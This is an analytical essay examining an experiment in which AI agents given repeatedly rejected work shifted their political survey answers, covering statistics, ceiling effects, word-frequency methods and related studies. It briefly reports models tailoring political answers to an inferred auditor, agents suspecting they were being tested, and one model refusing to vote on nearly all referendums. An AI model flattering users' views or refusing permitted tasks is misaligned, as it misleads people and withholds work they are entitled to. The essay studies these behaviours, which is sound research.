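The wording of the survey statements on these subjects is unpublished, but each subject has a usual meaning in surveys of people. Redistribution means using taxes and public benefits to move income or wealth from richer people to poorer ones. People who support it can still favor a market economy and large differences in pay. Nearly every rich country redistributes to some extent, so agreement is a mainstream position unless the proposed redistribution is drastic.

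Someone can think the gap between rich and poor is too wide and still oppose higher taxes, perhaps because they blame monopolies or bad schools and would rather fix those. In the experiments by Kuziemko and colleagues, people's views of inequality moved much more than their support for most policies. Sonnet became both more critical of inequality and more supportive of redistribution.

Labor unions let workers bargain with an employer as a group. Supporters think workers should have that power, and usually that the law should protect it. This doesn't require a larger state, and some people like unions because they can raise wages without government spending.

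The belief that AI companies owe their models fair treatment doesn't clearly belong to the left or the right. It assumes that a model can be treated unfairly, which many socialists would deny and some free-market economists might accept. It is also the only one of the four subjects directly about AI systems like the agent itself. An agent whose good work has just been rejected five times could agree with it as a comment on its own job, so this increase is weaker evidence of a political shift than the other three.

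### How strong the evidence for a difference is

The experiment could detect smaller effects in Sonnet than in the other models, because Sonnet had three independent runs and the others apparently had one each. If all five runs were equal in size, each had 3,680 / 5 = 736 sessions, or 368 in each work condition. The post doesn't give run sizes, but equal runs would fit the design, since 736 sessions divide into exactly 23 for each of the 32 combinations of working conditions.

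With n sessions in each condition, the standard error of a small Cohen's d is about √(2/n). At the usual 5% threshold, an observed d counts as distinguishable from zero if it is more than 1.96 standard errors away:

One run: 1.96 × √(2/368) ≈ 0.145

Three pooled runs: 1.96 × √(2/1,104) ≈ 0.083

An observed d of 0.10 would therefore count as an effect in Sonnet but as no clear effect in GPT-5.2. Because these thresholds apply to the observed d, a true effect of exactly 0.145 would miss the threshold in about half of single runs, since chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. An 80% chance of detection would require a true d of about 0.21 with one run, or 0.12 with three.

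Those are still small effects. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a d of 0.21 would be a shift of about a tenth of a point. The researchers therefore probably didn't miss large increases in GPT-5.2 or Gemini, but they could have missed small ones.

A statistically significant effect in one model and a nonsignificant one in another would not, by themselves, show that the models responded differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grinding work raised support for unions by a d of 0.20 in Sonnet and 0.12 in GPT-5.2. Sonnet's result clears its threshold of 0.083, while GPT-5.2's misses its threshold of 0.145. But the gap between them is only 0.08, and the gap has a standard error of its own, which combines the uncertainty in both estimates:

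√(0.043² + 0.074²) ≈ 0.085

The gap between the two models is less than one standard error, so they could easily have responded equally. It would have to be about 0.17 to be distinguishable from zero.

The appropriate analysis is an interaction test, which compares the two shifts directly, but the text of the post doesn't report one. The difference between them would easily be statistically significant if Sonnet's increases were close to its d of 0.6 on legitimacy and the other models' were near zero, but it might not be if Sonnet's were nearer to 0.2.

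Models also differ in how much their answers vary, and more variation makes a shift harder to detect. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared models' simulated answers about life satisfaction with real people's answers. Within income groups, the average standard deviation was 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 2.17 for real people. If Gemini 3 Pro's answers in the work experiment also varied nearly twice as much as Sonnet's, its d would be only about half as large for the same raw shift. The comparison is loose, because variation among simulated people is different from variation among repeated sessions of one agent.

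Small effects from a single run can also be misleading, as another experiment with Sonnet 4.5 shows. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political survey questions to six models and varied how the person asking described themselves. When that person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the models' answers on 500 partisan questions moved slightly toward those of real Democrats. In the first run, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a little more than Sonnet 4.5, by 0.019 compared with 0.016 on a scale of distance between answers. Averaged over four runs, Sonnet's shift was almost the same, at 0.015, but Gemini's fell to 0.002, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

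### Meritocracy

The survey also measured belief in meritocracy, but the written results don't include a finding for it. The sentence on Sonnet's other effects lists four increases and omits meritocracy. Yet the discussion includes the claim that agents given grinding work became more likely to produce output showing "skepticism of meritocratic justifications for inequality."

One innocent explanation is that the sentence lists only increases, while skepticism would appear as a decrease in belief in meritocracy. Sonnet's score may have fallen without the researchers mentioning it. Another explanation is that the discussion refers to what the agents wrote, not to their survey answers. Futurism quotes a Claude agent as writing that without a collective voice, "'merit' becomes whatever management says it is." That is clearly skepticism about merit, but one quote doesn't show the average over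 hundreds of sessions.

The meritocracy scores may also have barely moved. This would be surprising, because meritocracy is the survey subject closest to what happened in the grinding condition. The manager rejected adequate work, so reward didn't follow performance. If agents generalized from their own treatment to society, their belief in meritocracy should have been among the first to weaken. A flat result would count against that explanation of Sonnet's shift and fit better with the idea that rejection triggers a familiar set of pro-worker opinions. Without a figure for meritocracy, the survey results can't support the claim in the discussion.

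### Baselines and room to move

Hall, Imas and Nguyen write that Sonnet was "the least progressive" of the three models at baseline on the views they measured. They don't give the averages in the text or say whether Sonnet came last on every subject. They report no survey before the task, so "baseline" presumably means the answers after light work.

Sonnet's lower starting point matters because the scale stops at 7. Answers already near the top can't rise much, and this ceiling effect can make two models that respond in the same way look different. Suppose grinding work leads a model to raise 30% of its answers by one point, except those already at 7. If it gave a 5 to every statement about redistribution after light work, its average would rise to 5.3 after grinding work.

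Suppose another model answers 7 nine times out of ten and 6 the rest of the time, for an average of 6.9. The 7s can't rise because 7 is the top of the scale. If 30% of the 6s become 7s, only 3% of all answers change, and the average rises to 6.93. The same push has shifted one model by 0.30 points and the other by 0.03. With one answer per session, the smaller shift would be a d of about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a single run of 736 sessions.

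The ceiling explanation works only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top of the scale, and they could be more progressive than Sonnet without scoring that high. A model that averages 5 could still rise two points, more than six times the largest shift in the reported range. However, the effective ceiling could be lower than 7 if a model avoids strong agreement with political statements. Both models did shift on system legitimacy, but this is compatible with a ceiling because a model can score near the top on redistribution and near the middle on whether society is fair.

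Törnberg and Schimmel found this kind of pattern in six models. The further left a model leaned at the start, the less it moved when the person asking claimed to be a progressive Democrat (a correlation of -0.79). With only six models, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 6% of the time even if there were no real relationship. For example, on the 30 most partisan questions, GPT-5 started closest to the answers of real Democrats, at a distance of 0.17, and moved no closer. Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.31, and both moved about 0.09 closer.

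If the newer versions behave similarly, a ceiling effect could explain why GPT-5.2's answers didn't shift in the work experiment, but would be a poor explanation for Gemini. The comparison is limited because telling a model that a progressive is asking hints at the desired answer, while rejecting its summaries does not.

Sonnet's lower baseline may also reflect caution more than conservatism. On a seven-point scale, a model that avoids taking sides will often answer 4, and a 4 on redistribution counts as less progressive than a 6. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that the companies' models differed in caution. Across 7,500 conversations on five topics, scripted users revealed a political identity and then pressed the model for its opinion. On abortion, GPT took a position with every kind of user and matched it to theirs. Claude took a position with strongly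 conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. None of the five topics was economic, so it is only a guess that the same caution lowered Sonnet's scores on redistribution and unions. If it did, grinding work may have made Sonnet less neutral more than it changed any political leaning.

More demanding survey statements would distinguish a ceiling effect from a real difference between models. A progressive model might fully agree that the government should reduce inequality but only half agree that it should cap the highest incomes. If grinding work raised GPT-5.2's and Gemini's agreement with the second statement, their agreement with the first was already too high to rise further.

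### Where other studies place the three model families

Other measurements give no clear sign that Claude is the least progressive of the three families. They agree that language models as a group lean somewhat left when researchers ask about policy. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with political parties and found that the models tend to take center-left economic positions. The differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini are smaller and less consistent, as two studies show:

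| Measure | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Most progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass questionnaire, -2 (left) to 2 (right), Törnberg and Schimmel | -1.10 to -1.18 | -1.10 to -1.18 | -1.23 | Gemini |
| Distance from Democrats' answers on 30 partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.31 | GPT |
| Role-play, -100 (right) to 100 (left), first set of scores, *PoliticsBench* | 24.8 | 29.1 | 28.4 | GPT |
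| The same role-play, second set of scores, *PoliticsBench* | 27.6 | 24.5 | 14.2 | Claude |

The first two rows include Sonnet 4.5 itself, alongside GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the Political Compass, Sonnet 4.5 was at most 0.13 points to the right of Gemini, on a scale that spans four points.

The other two rows come from *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through 20 role-play scenarios, including one about unionizing at work. Three models, one of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, scored the political values in the responses. The paper gives two sets of overall scores that rank the tested models differently and doesn't explain the discrepancy, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

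One scenario, about raising the minimum wage to $25, is closer than the others to the work experiment's questions about economic policy. GPT supported the increase, Claude opposed it, and Gemini was mixed or opposed. This fits Sonnet's place at the bottom of the baseline ranking, but it is a single scenario with an older version of Claude.

*Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose which researcher should receive scarce help, such as a copy of a paywalled article. GPT, Gemini and Claude all tended to choose people from low-income countries, such as Ethiopia and Rwanda, over those from rich ones. GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3 Pro's flat results on redistribution therefore don't suggest that inequality has no effect on these model families' choices.

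How progressive a model appears also depends on how concrete the question is. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 landed in a narrow center-left cluster. Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's official voter information. On these votes, most models agreed more with centrist parties than with the left. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and agreed most with the Green Liberals, a party slightly left of center, on both tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums in the main version of the test.

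Sonnet's increased support for redistribution and unions after grinding work might be limited to general statements. The survey didn't ask how the agent would decide on a particular tax bill or a particular union's demands.

### Later versions

The work experiment has no known rerun on newer models from any of the three companies. *Things Are Getting Stranger*, Free Systems' April 2026 notes on its projects, describes new work on prediction markets, voting agents and models' behavior under observation, but none on working conditions.

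*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), the most similar later study, measured frustration and rule-breaking instead of political opinions. When researchers rejected a model's work without explanation, its output was rated as more frustrated in all three settings where they tried this. Additional training made the increase smaller. A company's training choices can therefore affect how strongly a model reacts to rejection, which might also help explain why Sonnet's answers shifted on more subjects than its rivals' did.

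Training changes with each release, so the contrast between the models may not hold for newer versions. Timoneda compared two releases of xAI's Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. Claude Sonnet 5 could differ just as much from Sonnet 4.5 in how it responds to five rejected drafts.

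## Which working conditions moved the answers

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen found that the kind of work made more difference than anything else they varied. They call it "the key driver", specifically for views of system legitimacy. They report no "big differences" by how the agents were treated or paid, and their text gives no figures for pay, tone or the threat of replacement. The grinding condition combined several hardships, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the scores.

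### The four pay schemes

An agent learned how the team had divided its credits only after the task, shortly before the survey. When all four workers got the same amount, the agent had no unequal pay to object to. Many people accept the justification for performance pay, but an agent whose adequate drafts were repeatedly sent back had reason to doubt the manager's judgment of performance. The scheme that gave more to a human-operated system might also have seemed fair, since a model trained to serve people could think the human side should get more.

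The coin toss could not be defended that way, because nobody had earned the larger share. If unfair pay lowers faith in the system, the effect should be clearest in the gap between the coin-toss and equal-pay sessions.

Even so, a coin toss is a fairly mild injustice. Every worker has the same chance beforehand, and people often accept a lottery when nobody has a better claim. A manager who paid favorites more would have been a harsher test. The researchers also don't mention whether Worker C won or lost the toss, or whether the credits could buy anything, and an agent that lost a few worthless credits would have little to resent.

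Nguyen had expected pay to matter because his starting hypothesis was about work without reward. He told Lichtenberg that most people know the feeling of having "worked really hard to make somebody else rich." In the same interview he still partly attributed the effect to agents "not reaping rewards", though the pay result does little to support that explanation.

His hypothesis, however, is about hard work combined with poor reward. The average for a pay scheme can't test it, because half of the agents in each scheme had light work. The right test is whether unfair pay lowered scores more after grinding work than after light work. Hall, Imas and Nguyen ran every combination, so their data could test this, but they report no results for combinations.

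Other evidence suggests that language models are not indifferent to unequal shares. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied models' choices in dictator-style games, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum. Most models favored equal splits. The researchers then estimated the strength of this aversion with a standard model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For a player who receives x while the other receives y, the value of a split is:

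x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other player, and β measures how much the player dislikes having more. Keeping all of a $10 sum is worth 10 − 10β and an even split is worth 5, so the player prefers the even split if β is above 0.5. Cook and colleagues found more inequality aversion in the models than experiments typically find in people. This aversion was also easy to change. For example, models moved toward maximizing their own payoff when the researchers masked the social context of the choice.

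These games don't contradict the result on pay. A player who splits a sum evenly gives up the chance to have more, whereas Worker C had no say in the division and might have ended up with less. An agent could also think the coin toss was unfair to the team and still rate society the same. The researchers don't report asking the agents whether their team's pay was fair, which would have separated those who didn't mind from those who minded but drew no conclusions about society.

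### The manager's tone

Whether the manager was curt or respectful made no big difference to the agents' answers. Hall, Imas and Nguyen found this "somewhat surprising", given how much people discuss how agents respond to human treatment.

Tone was more likely than pay to affect the answers, because it was present throughout the manager's messages, while pay came up only once, at the end. But a curt manager had few chances to be curt in the light condition, where the work was accepted quickly, while agents in the grinding condition read five or six curt rejections. As a hypothetical example, if curtness lowered system legitimacy by 0.2 points after grinding work and had no effect after light work, its average effect would be only 0.1 points, which the researchers could reasonably describe as no big difference.

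Courtesy may also have mattered little compared with the manager's actions. Even a respectful manager in the grinding condition rejected adequate summaries without explaining why, which gave the agent no more information about what to fix.

### The threat of being "shut down and replaced"

The researchers report no separate result for the threat. They may count it as part of how the models were "treated", but they don't define that word. They call the work the key driver, so the threat presumably mattered less, though we don't know how much less.

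Some press accounts nevertheless attribute the effect to the threat. Futurism describes agents that began to complain after warnings of "increasingly cruel punishments" for errors. Mint describes the threat and the unexplained rejections as if every agent had faced both. There was only one threat, and it appeared in both light and grinding sessions, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them.

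It could still have made grinding work worse. A warning about low performers means more to an agent whose drafts keep coming back than to one whose summary the manager has just accepted. To check this, the researchers would compare two differences:

(grinding with threat − grinding without) − (light with threat − light without)

A negative result for system legitimacy would mean that the threat lowered that score more after grinding work. The Futurism and Mint accounts would then be partly right, though neither cites such a comparison.

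### A null result is not proof of no effect

An effect of pay may have been too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment was less sensitive to pay than to the kind of work, because it divided the sessions among four pay schemes and only two kinds of work. With five equal runs, Sonnet had 552 sessions per pay scheme, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had 184 each. The smallest observed d between the coin toss and equal pay that would count as distinguishable from zero is then:

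Sonnet: 1.96 × √(2/552) ≈ 0.12

GPT-5.2 or Gemini: 1.96 × √(2/184) ≈ 0.20

For grinding versus light work, the detection thresholds were about 0.08 for Sonnet and 0.145 for the other models. The effects of combined conditions are even harder to detect. The comparison for threat and work has four groups, which raises the thresholds to about 0.17 for Sonnet and 0.29 for the others.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to set a limit below which a difference doesn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Suppose the limit is a d of 0.2 in either direction, and the coin toss produced an observed d of 0.05 in both Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Sonnet's interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.17, so the effect would count as negligible. GPT-5.2's would run from about −0.15 to 0.25, so an effect large enough to matter would still be possible. Hall, Imas and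 Nguyen give no intervals for pay or treatment, so readers can't make this check.

The two treatments also differed in size. Agents learned about pay in a single message, while rejection filled most of a grinding conversation, with five or six failed drafts. The pay message may have had some extra effect because it came so close to the survey, but it was still a small treatment by comparison. A fairer test would have the manager toss a coin for credits after every draft, or reject only one draft. Without that test, the result shows that a lot of rejection had more effect than a little unfair pay, which is a much weaker claim than that agents care about work and not about money.

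### What the grinding condition combined

Agents in the grinding condition redid the same summary several times, and the manager rejected their work unfairly and without explanation. The conversation also grew longer and filled up with the agent's own failed attempts, so the repetition, the rejections, and the length and content of the conversation all varied together.

In a remark to WIRED that Futurism quotes, Hall names three of these parts: doing the task repeatedly, hearing that the answer wasn't good enough, and getting no direction on how to fix it. He hypothesizes that together they push the model into the persona of someone in an unpleasant workplace. Any one of them might be enough to have that effect.

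A follow-up could separate the parts by adding sessions that each change as little as possible:

| Added group | What the manager does | Compare with | Part it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long light work | Accepts six different summaries, each with specific feedback | Light condition | More work and a longer conversation |
| Neutral repetition | Asks for six versions of one summary and judges none of them | Grinding condition | Rejection |
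| Explained rejection | Rejects each draft and names a specific change to make | Grinding condition | Lack of explanation |
| Deserved rejection | Rejects drafts that have real faults, without explanation | Grinding condition | Unfairness of the verdict |
| Hidden drafts | Rejects adequate drafts, while the researchers remove earlier drafts from the conversation | Grinding condition | The agent's own earlier text |

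If scores were as low after neutral repetition as after grinding work, rejection would be irrelevant and the likely cause would be repetition or length. If scores were as high after explained rejection as after light work, the main problem would be the missing explanation, and a company could fix it cheaply by having managers give reasons.

Such a study needn't be larger than the original. Testing one model in these five groups and the two original conditions, with pay, tone and threat held constant, would take 7 × 368 = 2,576 sessions. Each comparison would be as precise as the original comparison of grinding and light work in a single run. No known published experiment has done this with a political survey, but two have isolated tedium and rejection and measured other outcomes.

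### Tedious work without rejection

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested whether models avoid tedious work when they have a choice. Each of 20 models chose between a shorter version of a task and one exactly twice as long, then had to do the version it chose. Three tasks were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals), and three were creative, such as inventing crossword clues. Most choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, and each model made 900 choices.

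The researchers estimated how often each model chose the shorter version of tedious tasks and of creative tasks at the same output length, then subtracted the creative rate from the tedious rate. This accounts for a general preference for writing less, which would lead a model to choose the shorter version of both kinds of task. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones would have a gap of 0.3. The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious.

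The gap was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, it correlated at 0.83 with a general capability index. Among the nine that don't reason first, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

This makes tedium a plausible part of the grinding effect, since those agents had to redo one summary repeatedly and couldn't choose a shorter task. But Wang and colleagues measured a choice models made before the work, and a preference for short lists doesn't show that long ones change a model's opinions afterward. Summarizing a technical document is also less mechanical than sorting words. Researchers could test tedium directly by having agents convert 160 temperatures for a manager who accepts the result with thanks, then giving them the political survey.

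### Rejection without extra work

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, come closer to the grinding condition. They gave nine models tasks, and a user, in the manager's role, rejected the answers two to seven times, usually with a plain reply such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, although the models were told that one type had a solution. Others were ordinary questions, such as the capital of France, where the user rejected the answer whether or not it was right. They collected 4,000 responses from each model, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration. Only openly frustrated or distressed language counted, not long effort or repeated attempts.

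Gemma, Google's family of open models, showed the strongest reactions. Over eight turns with seven rejections, the average score of its 27-billion-parameter version rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of that version's eight-turn conversations reached a score of at least 5, which the researchers class as high negative emotion.

They also ran comparison groups much like those the political experiment lacks, apparently on the same Gemma model:

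- When neutral messages such as "Continue" replaced the rejections, frustration on the puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7. Neither a longer conversation nor being stuck on an impossible task was enough to raise it.
- When the researchers hid the model's earlier replies but kept the rejections, the average on the puzzles rose from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn about 14% of responses scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% when the model could see its replies.
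- When they put the whole history into a single message, the average reached 5.7 by the eighth turn, so the chat format made little difference.

In Gemma, rejection started the rise, and the model's own failed, increasingly upset replies amplified it. If the same holds for political answers, the neutral repetition group should score close to the light condition, and hiding earlier drafts should weaken the effect of grinding work. Both predictions are uncertain, because frustrated language and opinions about society are different outcomes. The puzzles also lack the unfair rejections of the grinding condition, since the model had failed to solve them.

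Soligo and colleagues also found some evidence that tone can matter. To collect calm responses for training, they told Gemma that it was naturally calm and added encouragement such as "Stay positive" to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, average frustration fell from 4.3 to 2, even though Gemma's answers were still rejected. This went further than a respectful manager would, however, because it also described a calm character for the model to adopt.

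### Do the same models react most?

The order of the models in these experiments doesn't match the political survey:

| Measure | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in system legitimacy after grinding work (Cohen's d) | Sonnet 4.5: largest | GPT-5.2: smaller | 3 Pro: smaller |
| High frustration in eight-turn conversations | Sonnet 4.5: under 1% | GPT-5.2: under 1% | 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro: higher than Claude and GPT |
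| Capability index, which rises with tedium aversion | Sonnet 4.5: 37 | GPT-5.2: 47 | 3 Flash: 46; 3.1 Pro: 57 |

The mismatch is clearest for Sonnet 4.5, because both the political experiment and the frustration study tested it. It responded to repeated rejection with little more than an occasional "ugh" or "argh", yet its political answers shifted most. If visible frustration is a good measure of upset, this counts against the simple explanation that rejection upsets the model and the upset changes its survey answers.

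The comparison is looser for tedium because Wang and colleagues show the gaps of individual models only in charts, and the capability trend only suggests that GPT-5.2 and the newer Gemini models should be more averse to tedium than Sonnet 4.5. They present GPT-5.2 as an example of a model averse to tedium, but its answers on redistribution and unions didn't shift after grinding work. Aversion to tedium is evidently not enough to produce the wider change seen in Sonnet.

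These rankings have weaknesses. Sonnet's large d partly reflects how little its answers vary, and Gemini 3 Pro, the version in the political experiment, appears in neither of the other studies. Training can also change a model's rank. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma, Qwen and OLMo reacted similarly before their developers trained them as assistants, which increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Brief further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%.

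## What the agents wrote about unions and hierarchy

Hall, Imas and Nguyen report in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* that "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the politically relevant words that most distinguished the agents' tweets and opinion pieces in the grinding condition from those in the light one. This finding is about relative frequency, so it doesn't show how many agents wrote about unions or whether those that did favored them.

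A word can be the most emblematic of a set of texts and still appear in very few of them. Lichtenberg blurred this distinction when he wrote that the researchers drew out the political words that "emerged most often" and, in the next sentence, called "unionize" and "hierarchy" the most "statistically emblematic".

### How researchers find distinctive words

Simply counting words is little help, because words like "the" and "of" are the most frequent in almost any English text. Subtracting one group's word frequencies from the other's has a similar problem. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) tried this on US Senate speeches about abortion, and "to" dominated the list of typically Democratic words while "the" dominated the Republican list.

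A common alternative is to compare ratios. The odds of a word are the number of times a group uses it divided by the number of times the group uses any other word. The log-odds ratio then compares the two groups:

log-odds ratio = ln(odds after grinding work / odds after light work)

A score of 0 means both groups use the word equally often, and a positive score means it is more typical of grinding work. The logarithm makes the score symmetric, so a word scores 2.3 if its odds are ten times as high in the grinding-work group, and −2.3 if they are ten times as high in the other group.

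Suppose, with invented counts, that the agents in each condition wrote a million words in total:

| Word | Uses after grinding work | Uses after light work | Odds ratio | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unionize | 40 | 4 | 10 | 2.30 |
| unfair | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

By this measure "unionize" is much more distinctive, although agents in the grinding condition used "unfair" 75 times as often as "unionize". The 40 uses of "unionize" came from about 2% of the 1,840 grinding sessions if no agent used it more than once, or from ten sessions (about 0.5%) if each agent that used it did so four times. The published result fits either case.

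### Why the method matters

The researchers don't name their method in the text of the post. If they used plain log-odds ratios, rare words could more easily get extreme scores, because small counts vary a lot by chance. A word that agents used three times after grinding work and never after light work would have an infinite odds ratio. The usual fix is to add a small amount, such as 0.5, to the counts. The word's ratio would then be about 3.5 / 0.5 = 7, not far below that of "unionize", from only three uses.

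In the Senate speeches, the odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which reflects how the two parties talk about abortion. But for "April" the figure was 7.4. To keep such oddities from dominating the list, Monroe and colleagues take account of how uncertain each ratio is. One way to do so is to divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error, which is roughly the square root of the sum of 1 over each count. For the invented counts this gives:

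unionize: 2.30 / √(1/40 + 1/4) ≈ 4.4

unfair: 0.41 / √(1/3,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 14

Both differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the order has reversed. If the researchers corrected for chance in this way, "unionize" probably had to be fairly common to rank first. If they used plain ratios, a handful of opinion pieces could have been enough. Even the corrected score treats every use of a word as independent, even though an agent that writes a whole piece about unionizing will use the word repeatedly.

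The chart is also limited to "politically relevant" words, and the text of the post doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. Other words, such as "rubric" or "revision", may have separated the two groups much more sharply. It is unclear whether the chart pools the three models. If it does, "unionize" could come mainly from Sonnet, which probably supplied most of the sessions. Opinion pieces probably supplied most of the words, because they are much longer than tweets.

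Agents with opposite views could use either word. One that wrote "AI systems have no need to unionize" would count the same as one that called for a strike. "Hierarchy" is even less clear, because it can simply describe a team in which a manager judges the workers' drafts.

### Two sentences about collective bargaining

The press widely quoted two sentences from the agents. Futurism quotes a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent as writing, "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is." It also quotes a Gemini 3 Pro agent. That agent described AI workers doing repetitive tasks with no input on outcomes and no appeals process, and concluded that "they" need "collective bargaining rights".

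Claude argues in this sentence that when only management defines good work, rewarding merit means rewarding whatever management likes. The argument closely fits the grinding condition. It implies that workers should have a say in the standard, but a works council or an appeals procedure could give them that just as well as a union could.

Gemini's sentence is more explicit, since collective bargaining is unions' main activity, but it is less clear about who should have the right to bargain. Futurism's version adds "tech workers" in brackets after "they", which would make the sentence a demand on behalf of people. Without the insertion, it reads most naturally as saying that AI workers need bargaining rights.

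Futurism doesn't specify whether the two sentences come from tweets, opinion pieces or other writing, though both are short enough for a tweet. Neither contains "unionize" or "hierarchy", so a count of those words would miss both of the best-known statements about collective power.

### Why a quotation and an average can disagree

Gemini wrote the most direct call for collective bargaining, but its average support for unions did not measurably rise after grinding work, while Sonnet's did.

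The sentence may be unusual. Suppose ten of the estimated 368 Gemini agents in the grinding condition wrote passionately about unions and also rated unions two points higher than they otherwise would have. The average would rise by (10 × 2) / 368 ≈ 0.05 points. If Gemini's answers had a standard deviation of 0.5, an observed shift would have to be at least about 0.07 points to be distinguishable from zero. Ten agents could therefore supply enough quotations for a news article without detectably changing the average.

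The sentence could also be typical of Gemini, which gave more progressive answers than Sonnet at baseline and may have favored unions after both kinds of work. Unlike the survey result, which is a difference between two conditions, the quotation comes from a single session. To know whether grinding work influenced it, we would need to know how often Gemini agents wrote something similar after light work.

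A single model's ratings and free text can also differ. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious political topics, using both five-point ratings and free-text answers. In the seven models with openly available weights, the two correlated only moderately (0.58) and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases. Free-text answers also varied more from run to run than ratings did.

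The same study suggests that free text may respond more strongly than ratings to what comes before it. The researchers built politically slanted assumptions into some prompts and measured the gap between answers to prompts slanted in opposite directions. In Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are smaller, newer relatives of the models in the work experiment, the gap was 0.70 to 1.79 points in free text and 0.34 to 0.92 points in ratings. The comparison is rough because the two formats used different tasks. But if five unexplained rejections act like a slanted assumption, they could change what Gemini writes about work without much affecting how it rates a general statement about unions.

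### What the texts add to the survey

A survey statement about unions gives the agent a topic to rate, whereas in a tweet or an opinion piece the agent has to decide what to write about. The researchers say they used no ideological prompting, so an agent that argued for unionizing after its summary was rejected made that connection itself. Free text also avoids a known problem with agree-or-disagree questions, where language models tend to agree.

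The survey may have influenced the agents' choice of theme, however. The post doesn't make clear whether the agents wrote their texts before or after it. If the survey came first, every agent had just rated statements about unions, redistribution and inequality, and those words were in its context window when it started writing. Both groups took the same survey, so this can't by itself explain why "unionize" was more typical of grinding work, but it could explain why the word came up at all. If the writing came first, an agent that had just argued for unions in an opinion piece would have that argument in its context window when it rated them, and the survey scores would no longer be independent evidence.

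The assignment also encouraged complaint. Opinion pieces usually argue that something should change, and people often complain about work on social media. Hall told Lichtenberg that grinding work puts models "into the context of these Reddit threads" in which people complain about such work. Asking for a tweet moves the model even closer to that kind of writing. The notes for later agents, by contrast, rarely mentioned politics.

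*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) shows how much a model's measured political leaning depends on the type of request. Chalkidis sent GPT-5.4 mini political prompts that asked for information, for the model's opinion, or for help writing something such as an essay or a social media post. Three other models rated each response from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral. When realistic prompts expressed a pro-immigration view, the responses leaned 0.92 points toward that side if the user asked for an opinion and 1.82 points if the user asked for help with writing. Chalkidis concludes that responses to writing requests mostly measure compliance with the request.

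The agents in the work experiment were not told to take a side, and Chalkidis's results for neutral requests give more support to treating their texts as evidence. When a realistic writing request about immigration was neutral, the average response was also neutral (0.00), so a request for an opinion piece doesn't automatically produce a partisan one. But the agents were asked to write about their own experience, which was one-sided in the grinding condition. An agent that has only an unreasonable manager to write about will probably write a complaint, and unions are a standard remedy for such complaints.

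Both groups had the same writing assignment, so genre alone can't explain a difference between them. The word comparison is therefore decent evidence that grinding work changed what some agents wrote. The individual quotations are much weaker evidence because people chose them for being memorable. Nguyen, for instance, pointed Lichtenberg to some of the agents' striking demands, including "We are not just disposable code." Out of thousands of texts, a few would probably stand out even if grinding work had no effect. The researchers publish no count of pro-union texts in either condition, so their description of output "complete with support for collective organization" could apply to most of the grinding sessions or to a small minority.

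### What blind coding would add

Coding means reading every text and recording its content by fixed rules. It is blind when the coders don't know which condition a text comes from, so their expectations can't influence borderline decisions. For each text, a coder could record whether it mentions unions or collective bargaining, whether it is for or against them, and whether it is about human workers, AI agents or both. A separate code for complaints about the manager would show how often agents went from a personal grievance to a political demand. Another could mark texts in which the agent suspects an experiment, since the researchers saw clear signs of this in some of the output.

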